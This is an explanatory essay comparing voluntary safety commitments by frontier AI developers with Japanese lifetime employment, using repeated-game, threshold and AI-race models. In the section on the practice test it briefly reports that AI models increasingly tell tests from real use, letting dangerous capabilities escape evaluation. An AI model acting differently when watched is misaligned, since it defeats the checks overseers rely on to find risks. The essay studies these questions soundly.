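# Can voluntary safety restraint by AI developers survive competitive and investor pressure? Lessons from Japanese lifetime employment

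## What would it mean for voluntary restraint to survive, and why compare AI developers with Japanese firms?

Voluntary restraint is a costly limit that a firm places on its own conduct without a legal duty to do so. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted such limits. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and, in some cases, to delay a model that looks too risky. In the twentieth century, large Japanese firms made a comparably costly, unwritten promise to keep their regular employees until retirement age, a practice known as lifetime employment.

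Both promises are hard to keep for the same reason. A firm that limits itself gives up money or time that a less-restrained competitor, meaning a rival in the same market without that limit, can use to get ahead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safety spending among AI developers as a cost that rivals can undercut, and argues that once one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns,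 though critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the department without a supplier, but it did win the company some goodwill, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

Investors may also object to restraint. A start-up can lose its backers if it fails to gain ground on competitors or to grow its revenue as promised. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to AI, arguing that the race for market share already reduces the care managers take over unlikely catastrophes, and that fear for the firm's survival reduces it further.

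Economists can follow Japanese lifetime employment through four decades of survey data, which cover a banking crisis, two deep recessions and a period in which banks and other friendly shareholders sold much of their stock. By contrast, Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy only in September 2023. No published study appears to compare the two cases in full, so there is no established method for doing so, and the three tests of survival used here are provisional and have no standing in the literature.

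### The large Japanese firm around 1980

According to *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (Ahmadjian and Robinson, 2001), by the 1980s virtually all large Japanese firms assured a job until retirement to the men they hired straight from high school or college. These regular employees, or *seishain*, trained inside the company and stayed until 55, when the firm might still find them a post at a related company. Non-regular workers, on part-time, fixed-term or agency contracts, had no such promise, and in a slump firms dismissed contract workers while protecting regular staff.

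The phrase "lifetime employment" therefore overstates the practice. *Lifetime employment in Japan* (Ono, 2010) estimated that no more than 20% of Japanese workers were likely to have an informal contract of this kind. Researchers tend to measure the practice among people who have already settled in a job. *Long-term Employment in Japan* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2026), for example, defines a core employee as a worker with at least five years at the same firm.

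Economists call lifetime employment an implicit contract, a promise that courts don't enforce but that holds because whoever breaks it would lose future cooperation. The firm promises not to lay employees off, and they promise not to quit. How far Japanese courts came to enforce the firm's side is disputed. Managers and officials told Ahmadjian and Robinson that a firm known for cutting jobs could expect trouble hiring, and perhaps selling its products. But keeping the promise was expensive. Schaede (2006) explains in *The Strategic Logic of Japanese Keiretsu, Main Banks and Cross-Shareholdings, Revisited* that it turned a large part of the wage bill into a fixed cost. Firms therefore needed more sales to break even, and almost any sale with a positive margin was worth having. When growth stopped in the 1990s, estimates of the number of surplus employees in Japan reached 6 million.

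The owners of these firms mostly did not press them to shed the surplus. A stable shareholder is one that managers can expect to keep its shares and support them, whatever the short-term return. Miyajima and Kuroki (2006), in *The Unwinding of Cross-shareholding in Japan*, describe this as an implicit contract: the shareholder promises not to sell to an unfriendly buyer, such as a hostile bidder, unless the company's finances get so bad that it stops paying dividends. The firms' unenforceable promise to their workers therefore rested partly on an unenforceable promise from their shareholders. Miyajima and Kuroki found that banks, insurers and other companies holding shares for the long term owned 62.2% of the stock in 1974, and this ownership structure changed little until the early 1990s. Much of it consisted of cross-shareholding, in which firms hold each other's shares mainly to cement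 a business relationship.

Many of the largest companies also belonged to a keiretsu, a group of firms that held each other's shares, lent to and traded with each other, and exchanged staff. Schaede describes six big groups that spanned many industries. Each member held only a small stake in any other, but together the members owned 20% to 30% of the group's equity. They also preferred to buy from one another, even when a member was overpriced or in trouble. Each group centered on a main bank, which was a firm's largest lender and held some of its shares. The bank monitored the firm's management closely and organized a rescue if the firm got into trouble, and its loans reassured other lenders. This support mattered because large firms borrowed heavily. Schaede puts their debt at almost six times their equity at its peak in the mid-1970s.

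*Overview of the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (Arikawa, Miyajima and Saito, 2025) borrows an earlier description of the president of such a company as more of a "top employee" than a representative of the shareholders. This is generally called stakeholder capitalism, in which managers weigh the interests of employees, lenders and trading partners as well as shareholders. According to Gotoh's *Industrial Associations as Ideational Platforms*, the Japanese version emphasizes stable employment for regular workers.

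### The frontier AI developer in 2026

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build models at the limit of what the technology can do. They make their safety promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. The documents have different names. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic calls a "voluntary framework" on the opening page. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

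Developers can judge danger by total risk or by marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create. If a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but a competitor already sells a model that could do the same, the new model's total risk may be grave while its marginal risk is close to zero. A promise to limit marginal risk therefore allows riskier models as competitors advance, even if its wording stays the same.

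The most demanding form of restraint under discussion is pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement among developers. Anthropic will not slow down alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's October 2026 filing for prospective shareholders. On this reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but wants the other restraints to apply across the industry.

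AI developers have very large spending commitments that make restraint harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised from investors. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, although quarterly revenue had just grown by 45% and the company is clearly planning for further growth. Japanese firms also had fixed costs, but theirs came from the promise of lifetime employment itself. An AI developer's fixed cost is computing power, and a safety promise that delays a product also delays the income needed to pay for that computing power.

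The ownership of these companies varies, and Anthropic's is the most unusual. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that Mowshowitz dissects, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust of people with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. None of this obliges outside investors to be patient. Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some of them might value the shares at a discount because of the public benefit status.

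### Three tests of survival

Whether a promise has survived depends on three separate questions: whether it remains in the text, whether practice follows it, and whether it still covers the same people or cases. People who disagree about survival are often answering different questions. A promise can also survive in all three senses and still be unwise. Critics have long blamed lifetime employment for keeping workers in the wrong jobs, and a developer may rewrite a safety framework because it has learned that a threshold was in the wrong place.

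The text test is whether the promise keeps its wording and its force. For AI developers the evidence is public. Anthropic's policy comes with a changelog of nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the revisions may be clarifications, so their number matters less than what each version commits the company to. The February 2026 version narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a model. Lifetime employment had no document to revise, so the closest equivalent for Japan is what business leaders were willing to say in public. By that measure the promise weakened in the 1990s. Elite business organizations called for "flexibility" in employment, and in a 1998 poll cited by Ahmadjian and Robinson, over 70% of the executives who responded thought their firms needed to revise the system.

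The practice test is whether conduct follows the promise, whatever anyone says about it. The Japanese evidence on this is unusually good. Kambayashi and Kato used a government survey of more than a million people to estimate how many workers stay at the same firm. They measured the share of the population with a given age and tenure, then the share ten years later who were ten years older and had ten more years at the same firm, and divided the second share by the first. For college-educated men who were already core employees, the result is about 80%, with no downward trend between 1982 and 2022. So the change that the executives of 1998 were talking about did not show up in the data for these workers.

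Nothing comparable exists for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the companies design their own commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for evaluating them, which leaves outsiders dependent on what the companies choose to disclose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a developer could follow its framework faithfully and still miss a dangerous capability. A promise to delay also requires no sacrifice until something triggers it, so keeping it until then reveals very little, just as ten years without a recession would have revealed very little about lifetime employment.

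The coverage test checks who or what the promise still applies to, and it is the easiest to forget. Arikawa and colleagues find that after the banking crisis of the 1990s, Japanese firms largely kept their core employees, partly by using early retirement and transfers to group companies instead of dismissals. Firms also made much more use of non-regular workers, whose share of employees rose from 20.9% in 1995 to 37.3% in 2024. A firm that keeps every regular employee but fills each vacancy with someone on a fixed-term contract breaks no promises and passes the practice test. After thirty years, however, the promise will cover hardly anyone at the firm.

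The figure of 37.3% does not settle whether that happened across Japan, because the non-regular share rises both when firms replace regular jobs and when they add part-time jobs alongside them. Some researchers measure the core more roughly, by counting everyone who works for the government or for a firm with more than 500 employees. Ono reports in *Whither Japan's Lifetime Employment System?* that this group shrank from 23.4% of the workforce in 1985 to 19.2% in 2003. Ono (2006), in *Lifetime Employment in Japan*, also found that the core's share of workers declined, although those already inside were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. Kambayashi and Kato, who define the core by length of tenure and have data up to 2022, find no decline in its overall share. The evidence that the practice continued for core workers is therefore strong, but whether the core shrank depends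 on how it is defined.

For an AI developer, the counterpart of the fixed-term worker is a model, customer or type of risk that falls outside the framework's definitions. A company could keep its policy unchanged and follow it fully while more and more of its business fell outside those definitions.

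## When can a costly voluntary norm survive competition, in theory?

A firm that gives up income to keep a promise can still earn more in the long run if breaking the promise would lead its rivals to break theirs. Game theorists study this trade-off with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to what the others did before.

### Two rivals

Suppose two firms each decide every year whether to keep a costly limit on their conduct or drop it. If both keep it, each earns R, and if both drop it, each earns P. If only one drops it, that firm earns T and its rival earns less than P. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. Both firms earn more if they both keep the limit than if they both drop it, but in any single year each earns more by dropping it, whatever its rival does.

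Now suppose that each firm keeps the limit as long as the other does, and gives it up for good after the first breach. Later payoffs count for less than present ones, and the discount factor, written δ, measures by how much. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A firm that stays restrained forever collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts collects T once and P in every later year, which comes to T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as undercutting when

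δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from undercutting, and the bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount the firm loses every year once its rival stops cooperating. Restraint is easier to sustain when the gain is small or the later loss is large.

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the threshold discount factor is 4/8, or 0.5. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values permanent restraint at 60 and undercutting at 28, so it keeps the limit. A firm with a discount factor of 0.4 values permanent restraint at 10 and undercutting at about 11.3, so it undercuts.

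Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but not certain. If each firm expects the other to undercut, neither gains by restraining itself alone, and both can stay stuck at P however patient they are. The calculation also assumes the rival notices a breach within a year. If a firm can cheat for k years before anyone finds out, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). In the example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the limit if it expected to get away with six years of cheating, but would break it if it expected seven.

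### Investors who can remove the manager

The model so far treats each firm as a single player. In practice a manager makes the choice, and investors who dislike the lost income can replace the manager. Let h be the probability that they do so in any year while the manager keeps the limit. The manager receives each future payoff only if still in the job, so restraint is worth R / (1 − δ(1 − h)) to the manager.

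With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 60 when the yearly risk of removal, h, is 0, about 31.6 when h = 0.1 and about 21.4 when h = 0.2. Undercutting is worth 28 in each case. The manager therefore gives up the limit once h passes about one in eight, even though the rival has not undercut and both firms would earn more by keeping their limits.

This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the manager cares about the firm's payoff only while in the job and gets nothing after being removed. If a dismissed manager could move to a position worth about 10 in total, restraint would again be worth as much as undercutting at h = 0.2. The second is that investors never remove a manager who undercuts. If they were as likely to remove that manager as one who keeps the promise, undercutting would be worth only about 15 at h = 0.2, and restraint would be worth more. Frequent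 dismissals therefore do much less harm to a promise than dismissals aimed at the managers who keep it.

An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 also prefers 60 to 28, so it is less obvious why investors would want to remove a restrained manager. Some may plan to sell soon and give little weight to later years. Others may not be able to tell restraint from bad management. Japan's stable shareholders had promised not to sell to hostile bidders, which kept h low whatever they thought of the promise to workers.

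### Promises to people who can hit back

A third kind of investor gains from the breach itself. In 1988 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that broken implicit contracts could explain part of the profit in hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its management's wishes. The usual explanation was that the new owners would run the business better. But employees may have worked for years on the understanding that the firm would look after them later. A new owner who abandons that understanding transfers wealth from employees to shareholders, and the company may be no more productive afterwards.

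In *Institutional Complementarities between Organizational Architecture and Corporate Governance*, Aoki (2003) models a repeated game between an investor, a manager and workers who put effort into skills useful mainly at that one firm. A takeover that raises the share price may still make the firm less efficient, because workers who feel betrayed can stop cooperating.

Suppose that in the two-firm example this retaliation reduces a firm's payoff by 2 in the year it breaks its promise and by 1 in every later year. T falls from 10 to 8 and P from 2 to 1, so undercutting is worth 17 instead of 28. A manager with a 20% yearly risk of removal now keeps the promise, because restraint is still worth about 21.4. In this example, the workforce's ability to punish the firm offsets the owners' impatience.

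A promise not to release a dangerous AI model mostly protects people who have no dealings with the developer. They will not know which disaster a delay prevented, and they have nothing to withhold if the company changes its mind. Customers can withhold their business, but they may prefer to get the new model sooner. Anthropic rose up the download charts after it refused the Defense Department, which shows that customers sometimes reward restraint, at least when it makes the news.

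Employees are the group most likely to punish a developer on the public's behalf for breaking a safety promise, because the developer needs them and some care a great deal about safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) notes that former OpenAI employees who were unhappy with how the company handled safety founded Anthropic. But employees acting for the public are a weaker safeguard than employees defending their own jobs, because they may disagree about what the promise requires and their own income may depend on the company's growth.

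Outsiders also find it hard to check how a firm treats the people it deals with. Guedes and Brito (2004), in *Implicit Contracts and Dominant Shareholders*, give this as a reason a single dominant shareholder can be efficient. If they are right, concentrated ownership could help sustain promises that the wider market can't monitor, but only if the dominant owner wants to keep them.

### Supports that depend on each other

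In the example above, patient owners and a workforce that can retaliate are substitutes, since either one is enough to save the promise. Aoki thinks the supports of the Japanese system were complementary instead. He describes an institution as a shared belief about how people will keep playing a repeated game. Such a belief lasts because it reflects how the players behave, given what they expect of each other. Two institutions are complementary when the behavior that keeps one going depends on the other.

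His main example is a firm whose managers and workers constantly share information and adjust their work to each other, as in Toyota's design teams. Nobody can observe precisely how hard anyone else is working, so each person is tempted to work less and rely on the others. Dividing the proceeds among them does not solve this, so they need some outside discipline. Aoki assigns that role to a monitor, such as a main bank, that can see the firm's total output.

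The monitor's role depends on the firm's results that year. In a good year, managers and workers pay a fixed return to investors and the monitor, and share whatever is left. In a weaker year, the monitor takes control, pays everyone a fixed amount and keeps the surplus. If results are worse still, it covers the loss and rescues the firm. In the worst years, it closes the firm. The threat of closure frightens managers and workers more when they would struggle to find an equally good job elsewhere. They will struggle if most firms rely on skills learned in-house, because their own skills lose value when they move. The labor market therefore makes the bank's threat more effective, which in turn makes it easier to run firms that rely on in-house skills. *The Contingent Governance of Teams* (Aoki, 1994) had already linked Japan's imperfect labor market to its bank-centered finance in this way.

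The bank has to earn enough from the relationship to make a rescue worthwhile, or it will close firms that deserved saving. But if it earns too much from rescues, it will also keep failing firms open when they should close, and the people inside them will have less reason to work hard. Aoki warns that the discipline becomes unreliable when the costs and rewards of rescue change sharply, because nobody can predict any longer what the bank will do.

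His theory suggests that one part of such a system is hard to change alone. For example, a law that conflicts with the other parts may have little effect. Japan's Commercial Code gave minority shareholders some of the strongest rights anywhere at shareholders' meetings, yet shareholders did not normally control Japanese firms. The theory also implies that removing several parts at once could make the others fail.

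The Japanese evidence fits this only in part. Gilson and Shishido (2018), in *Japan Is Changing*, describe three features of the system between the 1960s and the 1980s that scholars considered complementary: a strong company community, cross-shareholding combined with a main bank, and keiretsu trade. They observe that industries and companies have since changed at different speeds. If the features had depended on each other completely, they should have changed together. The links may have been looser than the theory assumes, or the slower features may still be catching up.

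### How one firm can stop a cascade

The two-firm game leaves out what happens when many firms watch each other. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, migration and the spread of innovations.

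Imagine ten firms that all promise jobs for life. Each has a threshold, the number of other firms that must cut jobs before it will. The thresholds run from 0 for the first firm to 9 for the tenth. The first firm cuts jobs whatever the others do, which leads the second to cut jobs, then the third, and so on until all ten have broken the promise.

If the second firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first firm cuts jobs but the other nine keep their promise, because none of them has a threshold of 1 or less. The average threshold barely changes, from 4.5 to 4.6. If the firm with a threshold of 5 had moved to 6 instead, the cascade would have stopped at five firms.

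Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. Firms in an industry that keeps its promise may be almost as ready to break it as firms in an industry where the promise collapsed. Granovetter's model is relevant to lifetime employment because Ahmadjian and Robinson found evidence that Japanese firms waited for others to go first.

One stubborn firm is a weaker barrier in practice than in this example. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a small chance of acting against their threshold and let people change their minds, and much of the sensitivity to small differences between groups disappeared. In the stalled ten-firm case, suppose a crisis forces the firm with a threshold of 5 to cut jobs early. Two firms have now broken the promise, enough to set off the two firms with thresholds of 2,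 and the cascade runs through all ten. Macy and Evtushenko found that these effects of chance grow with group size, so they should matter less among a few AI developers than in a large industry.

The model also applies to starting a norm. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone will act as soon as one other person does, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens even though everyone wants it to. AI developers that would accept pacing only if it covered the whole industry could be in this position. If so, their refusal to slow down alone would be little evidence of how they would respond if someone else started.

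### Models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of ending in disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

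When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ is the range over which capability varies. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With enmity at 0.5, it falls to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

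Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. In the other cases, extra teams increase the risk. So employees who leave a developer in protest and start their own company punish their old employer, but they also add a competitor, which can increase the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams generally take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if everyone's capability is public. This is compatible with the repeated game, because rivals there need to know whether a firm is keeping its limit so that they can punish a breach, while the danger in the race comes from knowing how close the others are. An inspection that revealed whether a firm was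 keeping its limit, but not how capable its systems were, would help in both cases.

The race happens only once, so no team can punish another afterwards. That may be too pessimistic for companies that release new models every few months, but it would be accurate if one release gave its maker a permanent lead. Choi and colleagues describe how this could happen if a developer uses its better models to build the next generation faster and so pulls further ahead. In the two-firm example, raising the prize for undercutting from 10 to 50 would make a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 break its promise.

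*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) tests whether developers could escape such a race by making commitments to each other. In its simulations, pairs of developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Working safely costs money and is slower, but a developer who wins by working unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. Developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

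When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, two developers do best together by taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below about 33%, and they take it. If the chance is above about 78%, they work safely without outside pressure. In between, both would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. As the number of developers grows beyond two, the range in which they work safely without outside pressure shrinks and eventually disappears.

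Han and colleagues then let developers sign an agreement to work safely and punished those who signed and cheated by slowing them down. When punishment slowed the cheat much more than the honest partner, safe work spread through most of the dangerous middle range. When it slowed both equally, some developers signed and cheated anyway. Punishment by an outside institution had similar results. Developers who never signed faced no penalty, but honest signatories dropped their own restraint when dealing with them, so staying outside the agreement brought no advantage over those inside it.

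These commitments are voluntary to make but costly to break. Most frontier safety frameworks are voluntary but not costly to break, since the company that wrote the policy can usually revise it. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary measures need some form of enforcement. Their simulations also count only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster happens in the model, the unsafe winner loses its prize but nobody else is harmed, so a risk worth taking in the model could still be terrible for the public.

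Choi and colleagues include that harm in a model of two firms, each with a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now or test it for a period first. A safe product earns its firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays some liability and withdraws the product. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if the other follows later.

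Suppose that testing is perfect, the two periods count equally, and both products are safe or both are unsafe. Put the chance that they are unsafe at 55%, and the liability at 1. Early release then loses 0.10 on average, so the firms would earn most together by waiting. Being first is still worth something, and how much depends on the share of the market that the first firm keeps:

- At 80%, the advantage is worth 0.135, which is more than the expected loss. Each firm releases early whatever the other does, a race to the bottom.
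- At 70%, it is worth 0.09. A firm waits if it expects its rival to wait, but releases if it expects its rival to release, because the two would then split the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.
- At 60%, it is worth 0.045, and both firms wait.

At 70%, a believable promise to wait might be enough, since neither firm wants to release early if it trusts the other to wait. At 80%, each firm would break the promise even if it were certain that its rival would keep it, so the promise needs enforcement. Making the products less alike also helps. If their flaws were independent, the advantage at 80% would fall to about 0.06, and trust could prevent the race.

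Competition can also make firms wait too long to release products. When testing is unreliable, each firm may hold back until its rival has released to the public, so that it can learn from the result. Delay is therefore not always a sign of restraint, since a company may be letting a rival take the risk.

For rare disasters, competition may not be the main problem. Suppose a firm gains 1 from a safe product and owes 1 in liability for an unsafe one, and the chance that the product is unsafe is 5%. Early release then earns the firm 0.90 on average, so it would release at once even without a rival. If consumers gain as much as the firm does from a safe product, and a catastrophe costs society 100, early release costs society 3.1 on average. Choi and colleagues would first raise the liability, here to 50, so that the firm's interests match society's. They would then try to reduce the advantage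 of going first, and turn to direct regulation if that failed. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which is optimistic for a model whose weights anyone can download.

None of these three AI models includes shareholders, so they leave out the pressure that ends restraint in the earlier example with investors.

### Five candidate conditions

In theory, five conditions would make voluntary restraint more likely to last. None is strictly necessary, because a strong one can sometimes make up for a weak one.

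1. The people who benefit from the promise can retaliate if the firm breaks it, by withholding work, business or something else it needs.
2. The owners are patient, or at least unable or unwilling to remove managers for keeping the promise.
3. Rivals are under a similar limit, so that a restrained firm does not keep losing ground to less-restrained competitors.
4. The law raises the cost of breaking the promise, through courts, liability or regulators. If the law requires the whole of it, the restraint is no longer voluntary.
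5. Others can see a breach soon enough to respond while the response still matters to the firm.

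## Why did large Japanese firms promise jobs for life?

Around 1900, Japanese factory workers changed employers often, and large firms had no tradition of lifelong employment. Sumiya's *The Development of Japanese Labour-Relations* (1966) reproduces a government survey of how long workers had been at their current factory. Of 9,733 ironworkers, 52.5% had been there for less than a year and 11.7% for more than five years. Nearly half of textile workers had also been at theirs for less than a year. Skilled men moved to gain experience and better pay. Most textile workers were women from farm villages, and so many ran away that mills posted guards around the dormitories after payday.

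Employers did little to earn factory workers' loyalty. Moriguchi (2014), in *Japanese-Style Human Resource Management and Its Historical Origins*, describes factories where foremen hired experienced workers as needed and dismissed them when business slowed. The firms offered no training, and a worker who changed jobs took no pay cut. Guards searched factory hands at a separate gate, and many employers thought them "an uneducated, undisciplined, indolent, unruly, and untrustworthy lot". Large firms treated office staff better, offering regular pay rises, bonuses and company housing to keep the graduates they hired from universities and colleges.

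### The first promises

Factory workers began to get some of these benefits during the First World War, when demand for war goods caused a severe labor shortage. Firms introduced severance pay, which was lower for anyone who quit, and bonuses for long service. Uraga Dock, a shipbuilder, made its apprentices save part of their wages and paid out the savings only if they finished their training and stayed for five more years. Some of these ideas came from abroad. Mitsubishi sent a researcher to the United States to collect data on personnel policies, and a manager at Sumitomo Electric Wire modeled the firm's employee councils on those of International Harvester and Standard Oil.

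By the end of the 1920s such programs covered at most a fifth of Japan's production workers, and the promise behind them was weak. Employers encouraged long service in good times, then dismissed even skilled, long-serving workers in the recessions of the 1920s. Workers had no legal right to strike or bargain collectively. Their protests couldn't prevent the dismissals, but often reduced the number or won higher severance pay.

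The Great Depression tested these promises in both countries. *Implicit Contracts, the Great Depression, and Institutional Change* (Moriguchi, 2003) treats it as a rough natural experiment, because large American and Japanese firms had made similar promises in the 1920s but faced slumps of very different severity. Industrial production fell by half in the United States and by less than 10% in Japan. American firms tried at first to avoid layoffs by cutting hours and freezing hiring, but by 1933 most had given up. General Electric and Bethlehem Steel cut their workforces by half, and Ford by 72%.

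Most leading Japanese firms that had promised generous severance pay kept their promises, but long-serving workers still lost their jobs. In a government survey of more than 5,000 factories, employers dismissed about 5% of workers for business reasons in the worst year. The share of dismissed workers who received any severance pay fell from 72% to 60%, but the average payment among those who received it rose from 41 days' wages to more than 182, when the law required only 14. One man dismissed by a Mitsubishi shipyard after 18 years regretted losing his job but thought it "fortunate to receive an excessive amount of retirement allowance".

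Historians disagree about how the Second World War affected lifetime employment. Blomström and La Croix (2005), in *Introduction to Institutional Change in Japan*, summarize research by Moriguchi and Hiroshi Ono, according to which wartime regulations spread the practice beyond the leading industrial groups. Moriguchi's 2014 history finds that workers got around the rules against changing jobs, but that the wage rules had a lasting effect because they made regular pay rises compulsory for all employees.

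### The settlement after 1945

Japan legalized unions after its surrender, and workers living in extreme poverty joined them in large numbers. Office and factory staff formed joint unions, which forced employers to abolish the old status distinctions between the two groups. Some unions took over running their plants.

In 1949 the occupation authorities imposed a harsh deflationary policy, the Dodge Line. The government and more than 1,000 large companies then set out to cut about 490,000 workers, according to *Labor-Management Relations during High Economic Growth* (Ebisuno 2014). Union membership reached a postwar record of 55.8% of workers that year. Over the next five years, violent strikes broke out at Toshiba, Hitachi, Toyota, Nissan and other firms.

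Management won almost all of the major strikes. As the disputes dragged on, many employees abandoned their radical leaders and formed moderate unions, which then helped management modernize the firms. In return, these unions asked above all for job security. Managers had reason to agree because they had learned how much a strike over dismissals could cost. The union contracts contained no guarantee, but the two sides set up joint committees in which management shared information and consulted the union before making important personnel decisions. Unlike in the 1920s, workers could now see a breach coming and had a legal right to strike over it.

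Employers and some union leaders made a similar bargain nationally in 1955, when the new Japan Productivity Center published three principles. Firms would try to move surplus workers to other jobs instead of dismissing them, labor and management would discuss how to raise productivity, and managers, workers and consumers would share the gains. Kohei Goshi, one of the movement's leaders, advised both sides to gather the eggs "after fattening the chicken". The union federation Sodomei joined with conditions, while its rival Sohyo resisted at first. Disputes continued, with 4,551 strikes in 1970 compared with 612 in 2011. Ebisuno therefore describes the relationship as cooperation that rested on conflict.

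Rapid growth then made the promise easier to keep. Japanese income per person grew by an average of 7% a year between 1946 and 1973, so most large firms needed more workers. Stable shareholders also let them put market share, and the work it brought, ahead of short-term profit. By the late 1960s large manufacturers had combined job security with annual hiring of school leavers, extensive training and promotion from within, so the complete system was little more than a decade old in 1980.

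### Was it a feudal survival?

The practice became famous before it had fully taken shape. In *The Japanese Factory* (1958), the American scholar James Abegglen identified "lifetime commitment" as what set Japanese factories apart. He thought their organization had grown out of pre-industrial social relations. According to Kambayashi and Kato, he considered this feudal inheritance inefficient and in need of modernization. His view soon became mainstream in both Japan and the West. Phelan's *The Chrysanthemum and the Factory* places Abegglen's book in a period when American writers had largely replaced racial explanations of Japanese business with cultural ones that were also deterministic.

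Sumiya argued in 1966 that historical research no longer supported the theory that lifetime employment was a feudal custom. Such a custom should have been strongest at the start of industrialization, but turnover was extremely high then. The practice also appeared first among large modern employers, some of which were copying American firms.

Tradition may still have helped make the promise respectable. Ahmadjian and Robinson note that after the war, companies and the state presented the fairly new system as an expression of old values such as collectivism and paternalism. This could explain why people came to see breaking the promise as shameful, but not why firms made it when they did.

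### What the firm received in return

Factory workers often know how to do a job with fewer people, but they have little reason to tell their employer when they or their colleagues may be dismissed as a result. Moriguchi therefore considers job security the linchpin of the Japanese system. In the 1960s, job security helped manufacturers spread quality circles, small groups of workers who met to solve production problems. The circles used statistical methods from the United States, where firms had intended them for engineers.

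Job security also encouraged training. Workers have little reason to learn skills that are useful at only one firm if it may soon dismiss them, and a firm has little reason to teach people who may leave. Large Japanese firms discouraged leaving by raising pay with length of service, although pay also depended on supervisors' evaluations. They rarely hired mid-career workers, so anyone who quit was unlikely to find an equally good post. Research published by Aoyama Gakuin University describes a "late selection" system, in which firms promoted employees at roughly the same pace until the second half of their careers. Most employees therefore still had a promotion to work for.

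A simplified version of the repeated game in Moriguchi's 2003 paper shows when this exchange can last. Suppose that each young worker can learn skills that will later raise the firm's output by y, and that the firm promises to pay the worker b of this gain. No court can measure the skills, so the firm could keep all of y. But if it did, later workers would see no point in learning. The firm therefore earns y − b in every period if it keeps the promise, and y only once if it breaks it. With a discount factor of δ, the promise is worth keeping when

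(y − b) / (1 − δ) ≥ y, or more simply δ ≥ b / y.

If y = 10 and b = 6, a firm keeps its promise when its discount factor is at least 0.6, so a firm at 0.9 keeps it. But a firm that may not survive has less reason to care about later periods. If it goes bankrupt with probability q each period, its discount factor falls to 0.9 × (1 − q), and it breaks the promise once q exceeds one third. This fits the 1930s, when American firms faced a deeper slump than Japanese firms did. It may also explain why small firms, which are usually less secure, were less likely to make such promises.

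Distrust alone can also make the exchange fail. If workers expect the firm to cheat them, they won't learn the skills, and the firm will have nothing to reward. The joint committees of the 1950s made the promise more believable by letting workers check what management was doing.

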